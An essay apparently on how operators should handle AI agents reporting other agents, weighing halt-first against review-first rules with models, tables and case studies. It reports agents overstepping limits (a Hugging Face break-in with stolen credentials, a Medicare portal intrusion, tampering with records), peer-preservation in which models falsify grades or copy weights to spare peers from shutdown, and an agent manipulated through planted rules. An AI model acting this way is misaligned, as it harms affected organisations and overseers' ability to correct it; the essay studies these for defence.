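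Another researcher persuaded Ash to keep its rules in a document that he could secretly edit. He added a list of "banned" people and their alleged offences, and Ash removed people from the chat server when he asked it to enforce the bans. Another planted rule led Ash to email a second agent and try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked. An operator that wants to contain false accusations should therefore not let agents halt one another directly.

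Agents can also adopt one another's suspicions. One agent, Doug, refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. When Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, Mira agreed and decided to refuse such requests in future. Doug had received the request directly, so the warning was useful. Mira might have accepted an unfounded warning just as easily, but nobody tested that.

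Agreement between agents can be misleading even when their answer is right. Two agents rejected an email claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts. They checked this by asking the owner's chat account, which the impostor would also have controlled if the email were true, and each took the other's agreement as support. Shapira and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber.

One agent refused to send other agents a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions, and it resisted several attempts to disguise similar requests. Individual cases like these cannot show how often agents repeat a false claim.

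Copied reports are especially misleading if the operator only counts them. Suppose 10% of agents are violators and each agent is three times as likely to report a violator as to report an innocent agent. One report raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 25%, and three independent reports raise it to 75%. If two of the three are copies, the probability should stay at 25%. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' trading experiment, sharing notes often led all twelve agents to cast the same vote, so the difference between copied and independent reports could matter in practice. A report form could ask what the reporter saw for itself and where it first heard of the problem.

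### Excluding suspects from wireless networks

Engineers faced a similar problem in wireless networks where no central authority could settle accusations immediately. The devices, or nodes, might be battlefield sensors or cars that warn each other about icy roads. Each node had to decide which neighbours to ignore, and malicious nodes could accuse honest ones.

Many proposed systems exclude a node once enough of its neighbours have voted against it. Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, list several ways to attack such a system. Malicious nodes can vote falsely without penalty, gather in one place to form a local majority, or invent extra identities. A node can also avoid exclusion by misbehaving in front of fewer nodes than the vote requires.

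Clulow and Moore proposed excluding the accuser together with the accused. The accuser broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the suspect, and the other nodes ignore both. A single honest witness can stop a violator without waiting for a vote. A malicious node can still lie, but each lie removes only one honest node, and the attacker loses the node that lied.

The operator could halt both the reporting agent and the accused agent until the review ends. Agents would then have no reason to report first out of fear, because doing so would not keep them working. But honest mistakes would be more disruptive. In the backup example, the company would lose two innocent agents for an hour instead of one.

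The proposal also depends on conditions that AI agents may not meet. Honest nodes must give the network priority over their own place in it, and they must rarely accuse each other. Attackers must value keeping a malicious node in the network more than removing an honest one, but an attacker that can easily start new copies of an agent loses little by sacrificing one. The accuser and the accused should be of similar value. Clulow and Moore warn that a tiny sensor must not be able to exclude a base station, and a disposable test agent that could halt the billing agent would pose the same problem.

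*Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) studies cars that can vote to exclude an attacker, sacrifice themselves to exclude it, or do nothing. An exclusion lasts until a central authority makes the final decision, much like a halt pending review. Cars use temporary identities, which serve as the unit for every cost. A sacrifice costs 1, a vote costs 0.02, and each message from an attacker does 0.1 of harm. If exclusion needs five more votes, voting and waiting for the other four costs 0.02 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.42. This is less than a sacrifice, so a car votes if enough other voters are nearby. If each message does 0.3 of harm, the cost rises to 1.22, and the car either sacrifices itself or leaves the decision to later cars.

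The growing harm gave cars a reason to act early. In a version where the harm was fixed, every car did best by leaving the decision to cars whose turns came later. Many of those cars had driven out of range by their turn, and the simulation excluded no cars.

Requiring more votes makes false exclusions harder but gives real attackers more time. If M attackers have one vote each and an exclusion takes n votes, they can exclude at most M/n honest nodes. Raya and colleagues chose n to minimise n + M/n, which treats the delay from one more vote as being as harmful as one wrongful exclusion. The sum is smallest when n = √M, so that is the number of votes to require unless there are too few honest witnesses to supply them. With 16 attackers, four votes are best, and the attackers can exclude at most four honest nodes.

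They then simulated 303 cars in Manhattan, of which 5% to 30% were attackers. Their protocol, which adjusted the number of votes required to the situation, usually required only one vote. It removed attackers about as effectively as self-sacrifice and excluded fewer honest cars. A fixed rule of five votes was the slowest. It protected honest cars well when there were few attackers, but did worse as the number of attackers grew.

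A single vote was enough partly because honest cars rarely made mistakes. The researchers set the chance of mistaking an honest message for a bad one at 1 in 10,000, after finding that a rate of 1 in 100 could exclude many honest cars. Language models have been much less reliable at identifying who is at fault, although error rates per message and per report aren't directly comparable. An operator should be cautious, then, about halting agents on a single report just because a single vote worked for the cars.

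Raya and colleagues left it to later work to study attackers that choose the best mix of votes and sacrifices. In a follow-up, *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues added incentives that they say guarantee that malicious nodes are excluded even if they collude. That guarantee alone doesn't limit how many honest nodes the attackers can exclude first.

### Limits on halts and reports

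An operator can cap the number of agents that reports can halt at the same time. If a company runs 50 agents and sets the cap at five, a cascade can stop at most a tenth of them, however large r is. Once the cap is reached, further reports go to the reviewer while the accused agents keep working, perhaps with restrictions.

An attacker can fill the cap with five false reports and then steal data, knowing that no further report will stop it immediately. To prevent this, the operator could reserve some places for agents with access to sensitive data, or let a well-supported report replace the weakest one. The attacker could also report the five agents that everyone else depends on, so the operator may need a separate cap for each team or function.

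A cap is harmful when many agents really are breaking the rules. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a 10% cap would have allowed only 120 to be halted at a time. Such an attack can't be told apart from a cascade of false accusations by the number of reports alone, so when the cap is reached, the system should alert a human who can halt all the agents.

An attacker could exploit this too, by filling the cap with false reports and hoping the human will panic and halt the whole population. The human can quickly check a few randomly chosen reports first. If half of all reports were false, the chance that five random ones would all be true is about 3%.

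A report budget limits how many of each agent's reports can count toward an automatic halt, for example one a day. Reports beyond the budget still go to the reviewer. Raya and colleagues suggest a similar quota for votes. If the budget is b reports a day and a halt requires n reports, M attackers can cause at most bM/n automatic halts a day. Five attackers with a budget of two reports each could cause ten halts a day if one report is enough, and five if the operator requires two.

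A budget doesn't prevent a cascade among honest agents, because each of them has a budget too. If 50 agents can each file one report a day and one report is enough for a halt, a chain of accusations could still stop almost all of them. Requiring reports from two different agents would limit the total to 25 halts a day, but it would also protect a violator that only one agent has noticed.

As with reputations, the operator should assign a budget to whoever runs the agents, so that starting new copies does not increase it. Attackers can also save their reports and file them all at a critical moment, such as the last hour of a payment run. A cap on simultaneous halts limits the damage.

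An attacker could also trick honest agents into using up their budgets. It might run a harmless script that looks like data theft, wait for the test-repair agent to report it, and then start the real theft. The operator could restore an agent's budget when the reviewer finds its report wrong but reasonable. But attackers would then try to make their own false reports look like reasonable mistakes.

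## How much can a real violator do while its case is reviewed?

A violator that already has the access it needs can do its damage in seconds, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. One that still has to find passwords and security holes may need days. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took more than two days to get from their first message to their first working exploit, a way to break in through a software flaw. They then shared stolen credentials within 26 minutes. A review lasting a few hours would have allowed little harm at the start of the attack, but it would have been too slow once the exploit worked.

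### How fast the attack on Hugging Face moved

Many of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They looked for ways to fool the software that scored their work, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. The table combines METR's timeline with the one in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. All times are in UTC.

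| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares Hugging Face credentials that it found on the public internet | 35 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First exploit: a Hugging Face server gives out internal data | 19 hours |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appear on the board | 26 minutes |
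| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours |
| 12 July, about 00:00 | An agent has administrator-level read access to a group of servers | 8 hours |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators | 1.5 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Remaining agents download Hugging Face's source code | 23 hours |

Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and 53 of them posted in the three hours after the first message. When the first exploit succeeded, about 20% of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face. That share began to climb steeply at about 06:00, and hundreds of the 700 agents that eventually took part in the attack joined around noon.

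Investigators have found no evidence that any agent reported the attack, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The case shows how fast violators can move, but it doesn't test a review-first rule, because nobody was reviewing a peer report during those days.

Suppose, though, that a peer had reported the agent behind the first exploit at the moment it succeeded.

| Review time | Decision | What agents had done by then |
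|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 04:58 | Obtained internal data from a server |
| 30 minutes | 05:08 | Shared the stolen credentials, four minutes earlier |
| 2 hours | 06:38 | Started to join the attack in large numbers |
| 12 hours | 16:38 | Run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 24 hours | 04:38 the next day | Gained administrator-level read access to a group of servers |

After 05:04, halting the agent that found the exploit would no longer have contained the damage, because other agents had the credentials. Another agent also reproduced the exploit and posted the result on the board.

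If the report had been about the first message, even a 24-hour review would have ended before any agent found the Hugging Face credentials. But at that point the reviewer would have had little to judge beyond an agent asking others for help, which is much less alarming than a break-in.

OpenAI's staff had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. They traced the scans to a hacking test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Two days later, agents could run their own code in the store, and on 4 July their activity made it unavailable. Responders then discovered that agents had administrator access. A faster review would not have helped, because the reviewers had seen the message board and still let the test continue.

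### What agents did between an alert and a halt

A later alert better shows what agents can do while staff investigate. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual account activity in the package store. Responders began to stop the hacking tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

In the meantime, agents broke into OpenAI's research systems. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. By 17:00 they also controlled connection points that other agents were using for their tests.

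The alert came from software rather than a peer, and no rule required the responders to wait. But the agents kept working during the investigation, as they would under a review-first rule. Halting them 30 minutes after the alert would have stopped them more than two hours before they had read the secrets. The harm came in jumps, with each step making the next one possible, so neither the formula for steady harm nor the one for harm at the end fits exactly.

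### The response times OpenAI now aims for

OpenAI's technical report describes software that monitors agents' written reasoning and actions. When the software finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The safety, security and research teams have a second 30-minute limit for their response. If they can't establish conclusively in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

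The second limit combines the two rules. The agent keeps working at first, as under a review-first rule, but the operator halts it if the reviewer hasn't cleared it by the deadline. An innocent agent may therefore be halted because the reviewer is still unsure.

In the billing example, if staff learn of the report immediately and use the full half hour, another 15,000 records leave, for a total of 20,000. If notification also takes 30 minutes, the total is 35,000, the same as with the one-hour review assumed earlier. A peer report could avoid the notification delay if the system forwards it to a reviewer at once.

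These are goals, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when staff don't respond to a page. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned safeguards, so it doesn't confirm this. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitoring would have raised, which would determine how many innocent agents the deadline stops.

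### A breach that went unnoticed for 54 days

A deadline for reviewing alerts has no effect until a person or a system raises an alert. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI said the agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

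TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. OpenAI found it while looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The delays after the break-in were as follows.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 30 days |
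| The agency's security team sees the email | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the security hole | About 4 days |

Australia's own systems had not detected the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The choice between halting first and reviewing first made no difference here, because nobody reported the agent while it was working. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, so even an immediate report might have come too late to stop it. Such a report could still have exposed the breach 54 days before OpenAI found it. Other attackers could have used the same hole during those 54 days and the further month before OpenAI's email.

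OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public. The responsible minister said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. An operator could make the same mistake by sending peer reports to a general channel full of false alarms. A report that an agent is currently copying customer data needs to go to a channel that pages someone.

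### How a queue lengthens the review

So far, each review has started as soon as someone receives the report, but other reports may already be waiting.

Suppose that a reports an hour arrive at random, and one reviewer takes them in order and can judge an average of m an hour. Suppose also that the time needed for each report varies at random, following an exponential distribution, in which most reports are quick and a few take much longer. The average review time in hours, including the wait, is then

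T = 1/(m − a)

The next table uses m = 10, so judging one report takes six minutes on average. The last column uses the violator from the earlier example where the harm comes at the end. That violator finishes at a rate of 0.5 an hour, and reviews finish at a rate of m − a. The chance that the violator finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.5/(0.5 + m − a).

| Reports an hour | Average review time | Reviews that take over 30 minutes | Chance that a violator finishes first |
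|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | 5% | 8% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 37% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 61% | 33% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 78% | 50% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 95% | 83% |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

When 9.5 reports arrive an hour, the reviewer is free for only three minutes in an average hour and can hardly catch up after several arrive together. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows by about two reports every hour, so after an eight-hour day a new report has about 16 ahead of it and waits more than an hour and a half.

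A reviewer who averages 30 minutes still misses a 30-minute deadline in 37% of cases. To meet it 95% of the time, the reviewer can take only about four reports an hour and is idle 60% of the time. An operator that tries to keep its reviewers fully occupied will therefore often miss such deadlines.

A longer queue also keeps more agents stopped under a halt-first rule. On average, four reports are open at a time when eight arrive an hour, and 19 are open when 9.5 arrive. If each report names a different agent, 19 agents are stopped instead of four, and most of them may be innocent.

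When 9.5 reports arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average review time from two hours to about eight minutes. The operator can also move urgent cases to the front. If one report in ten is urgent, a single reviewer with the same load decides the urgent ones in about 12 minutes on average, while the others take 2.2 hours instead of two. The operator has to judge for itself how urgent a case is, as it does with the size of the harm, and not rely on the report.

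A violator can slow its own review by filing false reports against others. If eight reports arrive each hour, three extra reports every two hours can raise the average review time from 30 minutes to two hours. The report budgets described earlier would limit this if reports over the budget went to the back of the queue.

The formula also assumes that reports arrive independently, but a large attack can cause hundreds at once. If peers had reported each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, one reviewer handling ten reports an hour would have needed 70 hours to judge them all, longer than Hugging Face took to lock the agents out after the first exploit. When an attack causes many reports, the reviewer should treat them as one incident and decide whether to halt the whole group.

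### Preserving the evidence

A violator that keeps working can change the records the reviewer needs. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small, easily spotted tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In their reasoning, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, so METR and OpenAI may have examined different records.

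An agent that knows it is under review has an even stronger reason to tamper with its records. A halt removes the opportunity, a benefit the comparison so far has left out. A halt may also protect an innocent agent, whose ordinary work could overwrite the files that would clear it.

The operator can preserve some evidence without a halt by sending logs to storage that no agent can change. In the billing example, the system could also copy the export script, the contents of the folder and the agent's notes as soon as the report arrives. Letting the agent continue may then produce more evidence, such as which other agents it works with. This is reasonable only if the operator has already blocked the harmful actions and is watching the agent closely.

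A badly designed halt can itself destroy evidence. Most of METR's transcripts had small gaps, partly because resetting the agents' working environments had wiped recent activity. The system should therefore freeze an agent's environment when it halts the agent, and not restart it until someone has made a copy. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took the compromised package store offline and preserved its storage.

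The operator also has to keep other agents away from the evidence. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the rebuilt package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

### Making sure that a halt works

An operator can test in advance whether a halt works. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and checks that it has lost access to systems and has stopped acting. The article recommends testing agents as a team. It also notes that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools, so a halt must also cut those off.

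The events of 12 July show how much agents can still do after a partial halt. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped at about 01:30, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply, partly because the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for. Over the following day, the remaining agents still took credentials from servers in four cloud regions, entered Hugging Face's private network and downloaded its source code.

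Halting a single agent would probably have achieved even less. About ten hours after the first agent set up the message board, it gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others. If the operator had halted only the first agent after that, the project would have continued.

Copies of a model may misbehave for the same reason. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that when one copy goes wrong in a particular situation, others in that situation are likely to do the same. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but agents had a new one within three days. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can accept correction individually but resist it as a group.

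An operator could halt every copy of the accused agent's model, but that would stop many agents that had done nothing wrong. The operator could instead halt only the accused agent, its helpers and any agent that had used the same stolen credentials, and restrict the other copies while the reviewer checks whether they have the same problem.

An agent's access can remain after the agent is stopped. OpenAI began to stop the hacking tests on 19 July, but responders did not delete an administrator account that an agent had created that day until more than seven hours later. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models, but it found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is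 now developing tools to let responders find and stop tests across the company by the type of agent, task or workload.

The company in the billing example could run a drill using invented customer records. It would start an export, halt the agent and time how long records kept arriving in the folder. It would then check that the agent's credentials no longer worked, that its helpers and scheduled scripts had stopped, and that no other agent had taken over the export. If records kept arriving for ten minutes, a real violator could copy another 5,000 after the halt. The company would have to subtract that harm from the benefit it expects from halting first.

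## Does an immediate halt discourage honest reports?

An immediate halt may discourage honest reports, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments published in 2026, AI models often gave a false assessment of another model when an honest assessment would have led to its shutdown. The experiments included no scenarios in which an honest assessment led to a review instead, so they don't show how much a review-first rule would help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also kept quiet, but apparently for other reasons.

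### Why no agent reported the Hugging Face attack

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to hacking or cheating by other agents. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

In METR's analysis, an AI agent summarised the other agents' reasons. One agent noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board and treated it as the authority. For example, one that saw a private key in some logs asked the board for urgent containment.

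None of these reasons concerns what would happen to an accused agent. With so few cases, that is only weak evidence that agents don't care about it.

Some agents objected to what their peers were doing. One concluded that a peer's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. An operator can't assume that an agent willing to refuse or veto a violation will also report it.

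Loyalty may be part of why the agents didn't alert humans, though METR doesn't list it among the reasons. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. When one of them hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds. Agents that make such sacrifices for their peers might also be reluctant to report them.

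Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part in it, so most of the possible witnesses were also violators. An agent that reports an attack it has joined also exposes itself, and a halt-first rule could stop it along with the others. The operator could promise that such an agent would be halted but not removed.

### Two hotlines for AI agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two hotlines that opened in September 2026 to let agents report misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, built the AI Contact Hotline. An agent sends it a message through an ordinary web request. According to Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi*, the agent can put the message in the web address itself, so the hotline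 can work for agents with very limited network access.

The other hotline, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with fewer network restrictions, which can send a report with a single command. It also offers developers text to copy into their agents' instructions. According to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, this text tells an agent to report at once when it has credible evidence of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details.

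These services deal with two of the reasons METR found. An agent that knows the address can contact a human, and an agent with the instructions can't easily conclude that reporting isn't its task. The services help less with agents that treat a message board of peers as the authority.

A report to either hotline does not itself halt an agent. Multiplayer.it describes the hotlines as a way to inform people about possible problems, and advises checking every report before trusting it. Neither news account identifies who reads the reports. Someone outside the company that runs the accused agent would have to pass the report on before the company could halt the agent, which adds to the review time. A company should therefore also have its own channel, especially since a report written into a web address could reveal confidential details to outsiders.

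Heute counts three reports from agents so far, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. If that incident was the July attack, those two reports came about two months too late to stop it. Three reports are too few to judge whether the hotlines work, and they can't show how agents would respond if each report triggered a halt.

### When an honest assessment shuts a peer down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models will protect one another. The researchers gave eight models office tasks that affected the survival of another AI agent, called the peer. In one task, the model had to summarise a year of the peer's financial results and grade them under company guidelines. The results showed steady losses, so the correct grade was C, which meant that the company would shut the peer down. In another, the model had to score 20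 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that the peer would fail.

In other tasks, the model could intervene more directly by changing a setting that controlled the shutdown, or by copying the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server before the company switched off the old one. The researchers also checked whether models graded honestly only when they believed someone was monitoring them.

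Before or during the task, the model learned how well it had worked with the peer in the past. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways, even peers they recognised as uncooperative. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%. That is the highest rate across many combinations of model, task and peer, so it doesn't mean that models usually protect one another.

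Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer. The models worked out the relationship from documents they read during the task. However, real agents seldom see a colleague's trust score alongside a rule that a bad grade will get that colleague shut down. These details could make the peer's fate more prominent than it would be in real use.

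A separate group repeated part of the experiment with five of the models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports that models again favoured good peers over bad ones in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results from their published ones when they reran Gemini with their own setup. The replication is therefore better evidence that models favour good peers than of how strongly they do. Both groups used a small language model to extract the grades from the transcripts, although the second group checked 50 of them by hand.

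The second group replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, misbehaviour rates did not differ significantly between the human-peer and AI-peer versions. So the models don't seem to be loyal to AI in particular. They may be reluctant to do serious harm to anyone they have worked with, in which case a milder response to reports could make them more honest. But the experiment did not vary how serious the consequences were, and losing a job or being shut down for good is much worse than a one-hour halt.

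Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to do the task, sometimes because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is better for an operator than a false grade because it shows that something is wrong. But an agent that disapproves of halts can simply not file a peer report, and then the operator gets no such warning.

The operator may still find evidence of withheld reports in the agents' written reasoning. In the replication, when Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it almost always noted that this conflicted with its instructions and then justified it. If the test-repair agent finds the export script and decides not to report it, its reasoning might show why. Monitoring for this would take more resources, and other models may not reveal as much in their reasoning.

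### How many reports can a halt-first rule afford to lose?

A halt-first rule can prevent more harm than reviewing first even if it discourages some honest reports, because it stops each reported violator sooner. In the billing example, 55,000 records are still in the customer table when the test-repair agent is able to report. If it does report, all 55,000 stay there if the operator halts the accused agent immediately, but only 25,000 are left after a one-hour review.

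Suppose peers report 30% of such violations under a review-first rule. Their reports save an average of 0.3 × 25,000 = 7,500 records per violation. Under a halt-first rule, peers would need to report only 13.6% of violations to save as many. So halting first saves more records unless it discourages more than 55% of the reports. This threshold is the same for any initial reporting rate, because it equals the share of the remaining harm that a violator does during the review.

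| Review time | Records saved by one true report under the review-first rule | Share of true reports that the halt-first rule can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 52,000 | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 40,000 | 27% |
| 1 hour | 25,000 | 55% |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | 0 | 100% |

An operator with fast reviewers would therefore lose the most by discouraging reports. The table also leaves out wrongful halts, and including them would lower the figures in the last column.

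Discouraging honest reports also makes the remaining ones less reliable. Suppose that ten of every 100 reports are true, so p is 10%, just above the 9.1% threshold for steady harm. If the halt-first rule deters half of the true reports but none of the false ones, five of the remaining 95 are true. Then p is only 5.3%, and halting first is no longer the better rule. Agents that want a rival halted might also file more false reports, which would lower p further.

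A company can measure the effect by planting the same violation in several test runs and changing only what it tells the agents will happen after a report. The accused agent could be permanently removed, halted until a reviewer clears it, or allowed to keep working during the review. To reliably detect a drop in the reporting rate from 30% to 20%, the company would need about 290 agents per version, or more if teammates influence one another. It should also include runs in which no agent breaks a rule, because a response that discourages honest reports may also discourage mistaken ones.

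### How a halt reveals that someone has reported

Even an agent with no sympathy for the accused may keep quiet because it fears retaliation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models this problem in people. The model includes an authority, someone who may misbehave, and a monitor who can report misbehavior. The person who may misbehave can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority steps in.

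If the authority acts only on reports, the accused can infer from any action that the monitor reported it, so it can threaten to punish the monitor specifically for reporting. Suppose the billing agent threatens to delete the test-repair agent's repairs if anyone halts the billing agent. If the test-repair agent keeps quiet, no halt follows, and the billing agent never has to carry out the threat.

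An authority that acts too readily on reports can therefore stop receiving them. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, an earlier version of the work, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) conclude that a successful authority must make the link between reports and its actions less clear, by sometimes acting without a report or sometimes not acting on one. They also show that an authority can use unverifiable reports to place bounds on how common corruption is, even when some monitors have reasons to lie.

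An operator could make a halt weaker evidence of a report by also halting a few agents at random. Suppose a company has 50 agents and receives ten reports a month, each leading to a one-hour halt. At the prices given earlier, halting an innocent agent costs $700 in lost work and a restart. The table shows the probability that a given halt followed a report, as judged by an agent that knows only how many halts of each kind there are.

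| Random halts a month | Chance that a halt followed a report | Added cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 10 | 50% | $7,000 |
| 30 | 25% | $21,000 |
| 90 | 10% | $63,000 |

With 90 random halts, the billing agent would be stopped almost twice a month even if nobody reported it. Each time, it would have to either punish a peer that had probably kept quiet or show that its threat was empty. Punishing the peer by deleting its work would also give the operator new evidence. With ten random halts, a given agent would be stopped this way only about once every five months, so it could keep up a threat for much longer before facing that choice.

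Ten random halts a month would pay for themselves if they encouraged enough reports to stop one more $100,000 violation every 14 months. Some could double as shutdown drills, which would reduce their added cost. But the random halts have to look like real ones. If a random halt always lasts five minutes and a real one lasts an hour, an agent can tell which it was as soon as it restarts.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an authority should first get monitors to complain and then increase enforcement, without changing how much its actions reveal about whether a monitor complained. The company could start by halting the accused agent after two of its ten monthly reports, chosen at random, and adding six random halts. A reviewer would check the other eight reports while the accused agents kept working. If peers continued to report, the company could move to four halts after reports and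 12 random ones, and eventually to ten and 30. The chance that a halt followed a report would be 25% throughout, but the random halts would cost only $4,200 a month at the start.

A review-first rule can hide most reports from the accused agent with fewer halts. If the reviewer reads the logs without contacting the agent, the agent learns nothing when the reviewer rejects a report. With the reviewer from the earlier example, only 18 of 100 reports would lead to a halt, compared with all 100 under a strict halt-first rule. Random halts could then help hide those 18.

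How useful random halts are depends on why agents keep quiet. Some agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations intimidated their competitors, so threats between agents are possible. However, fear of retaliation was not among the reasons METR found for agents staying silent in the Hugging Face attack. Random halts also do not encourage reports from an agent that wants to protect the accused, because its report still gets the accused stopped.

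### When severe penalties make reports less informative

The final penalty can also affect reports. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) modelled an offender with several potential victims, who decide separately whether to report. When the punishment for a conviction far outweighs the benefit of the crime, the offender has a reason to avoid committing crimes against several people. A victim then knows that the others probably have nothing to report, and becomes less willing to accuse the offender alone.

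Each person's decision whether to report comes to depend more on whether the others are likely to report and less on what the offender did. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and crime becomes common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) found a similar problem when witnesses risk retaliation and a court adds up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

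A company that permanently removes an agent once enough peers complain could create the same incentives. A violator could harm colleagues one at a time, and each might expect nobody to support its report. The company could avoid part of the problem by investigating each complaint separately and using repair or temporary exclusion for less serious violations. The models assume that people consider what others will do, but language models may not reason that way when deciding whether to report.

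## How have other systems that suspend first and review later fared?

Suspending first seems to do the least harm when someone has checked the grounds beforehand and the accused can answer quickly. US courts let public bodies suspend people before a hearing under roughly those conditions. Copyright takedown rules require no independent check and make the accused wait, and mistaken removals can last because few people contest them. Computer clusters give a suspected machine a short time to respond before they exclude it. An improved version of that method cut wrongful exclusions by more than 98% in tests, while the typical time to detect a real failure hardly changed.

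### Suspension before a hearing in US law

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law", which normally includes a chance to be heard. A professional licence counts as property, and so does a public job that the employer can end only for good cause. Courts therefore have to decide when the government may suspend someone first and hold a hearing afterwards.

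They weigh three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The agency told him its provisional view, invited him to send more information and then stopped the payments. He could get a full hearing only after that. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this, partly because medical reports usually settle such cases and partly because recipients could see the evidence and answer it in writing before the payments stopped. A recipient who won at the later hearing would also receive the missed payments.

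The formulas for halting an agent include the harm from a wrongful halt, which resembles the private interest, and the harm that a violator would do, which resembles the government's interest. But they don't account for how many mistakes one more check would prevent.

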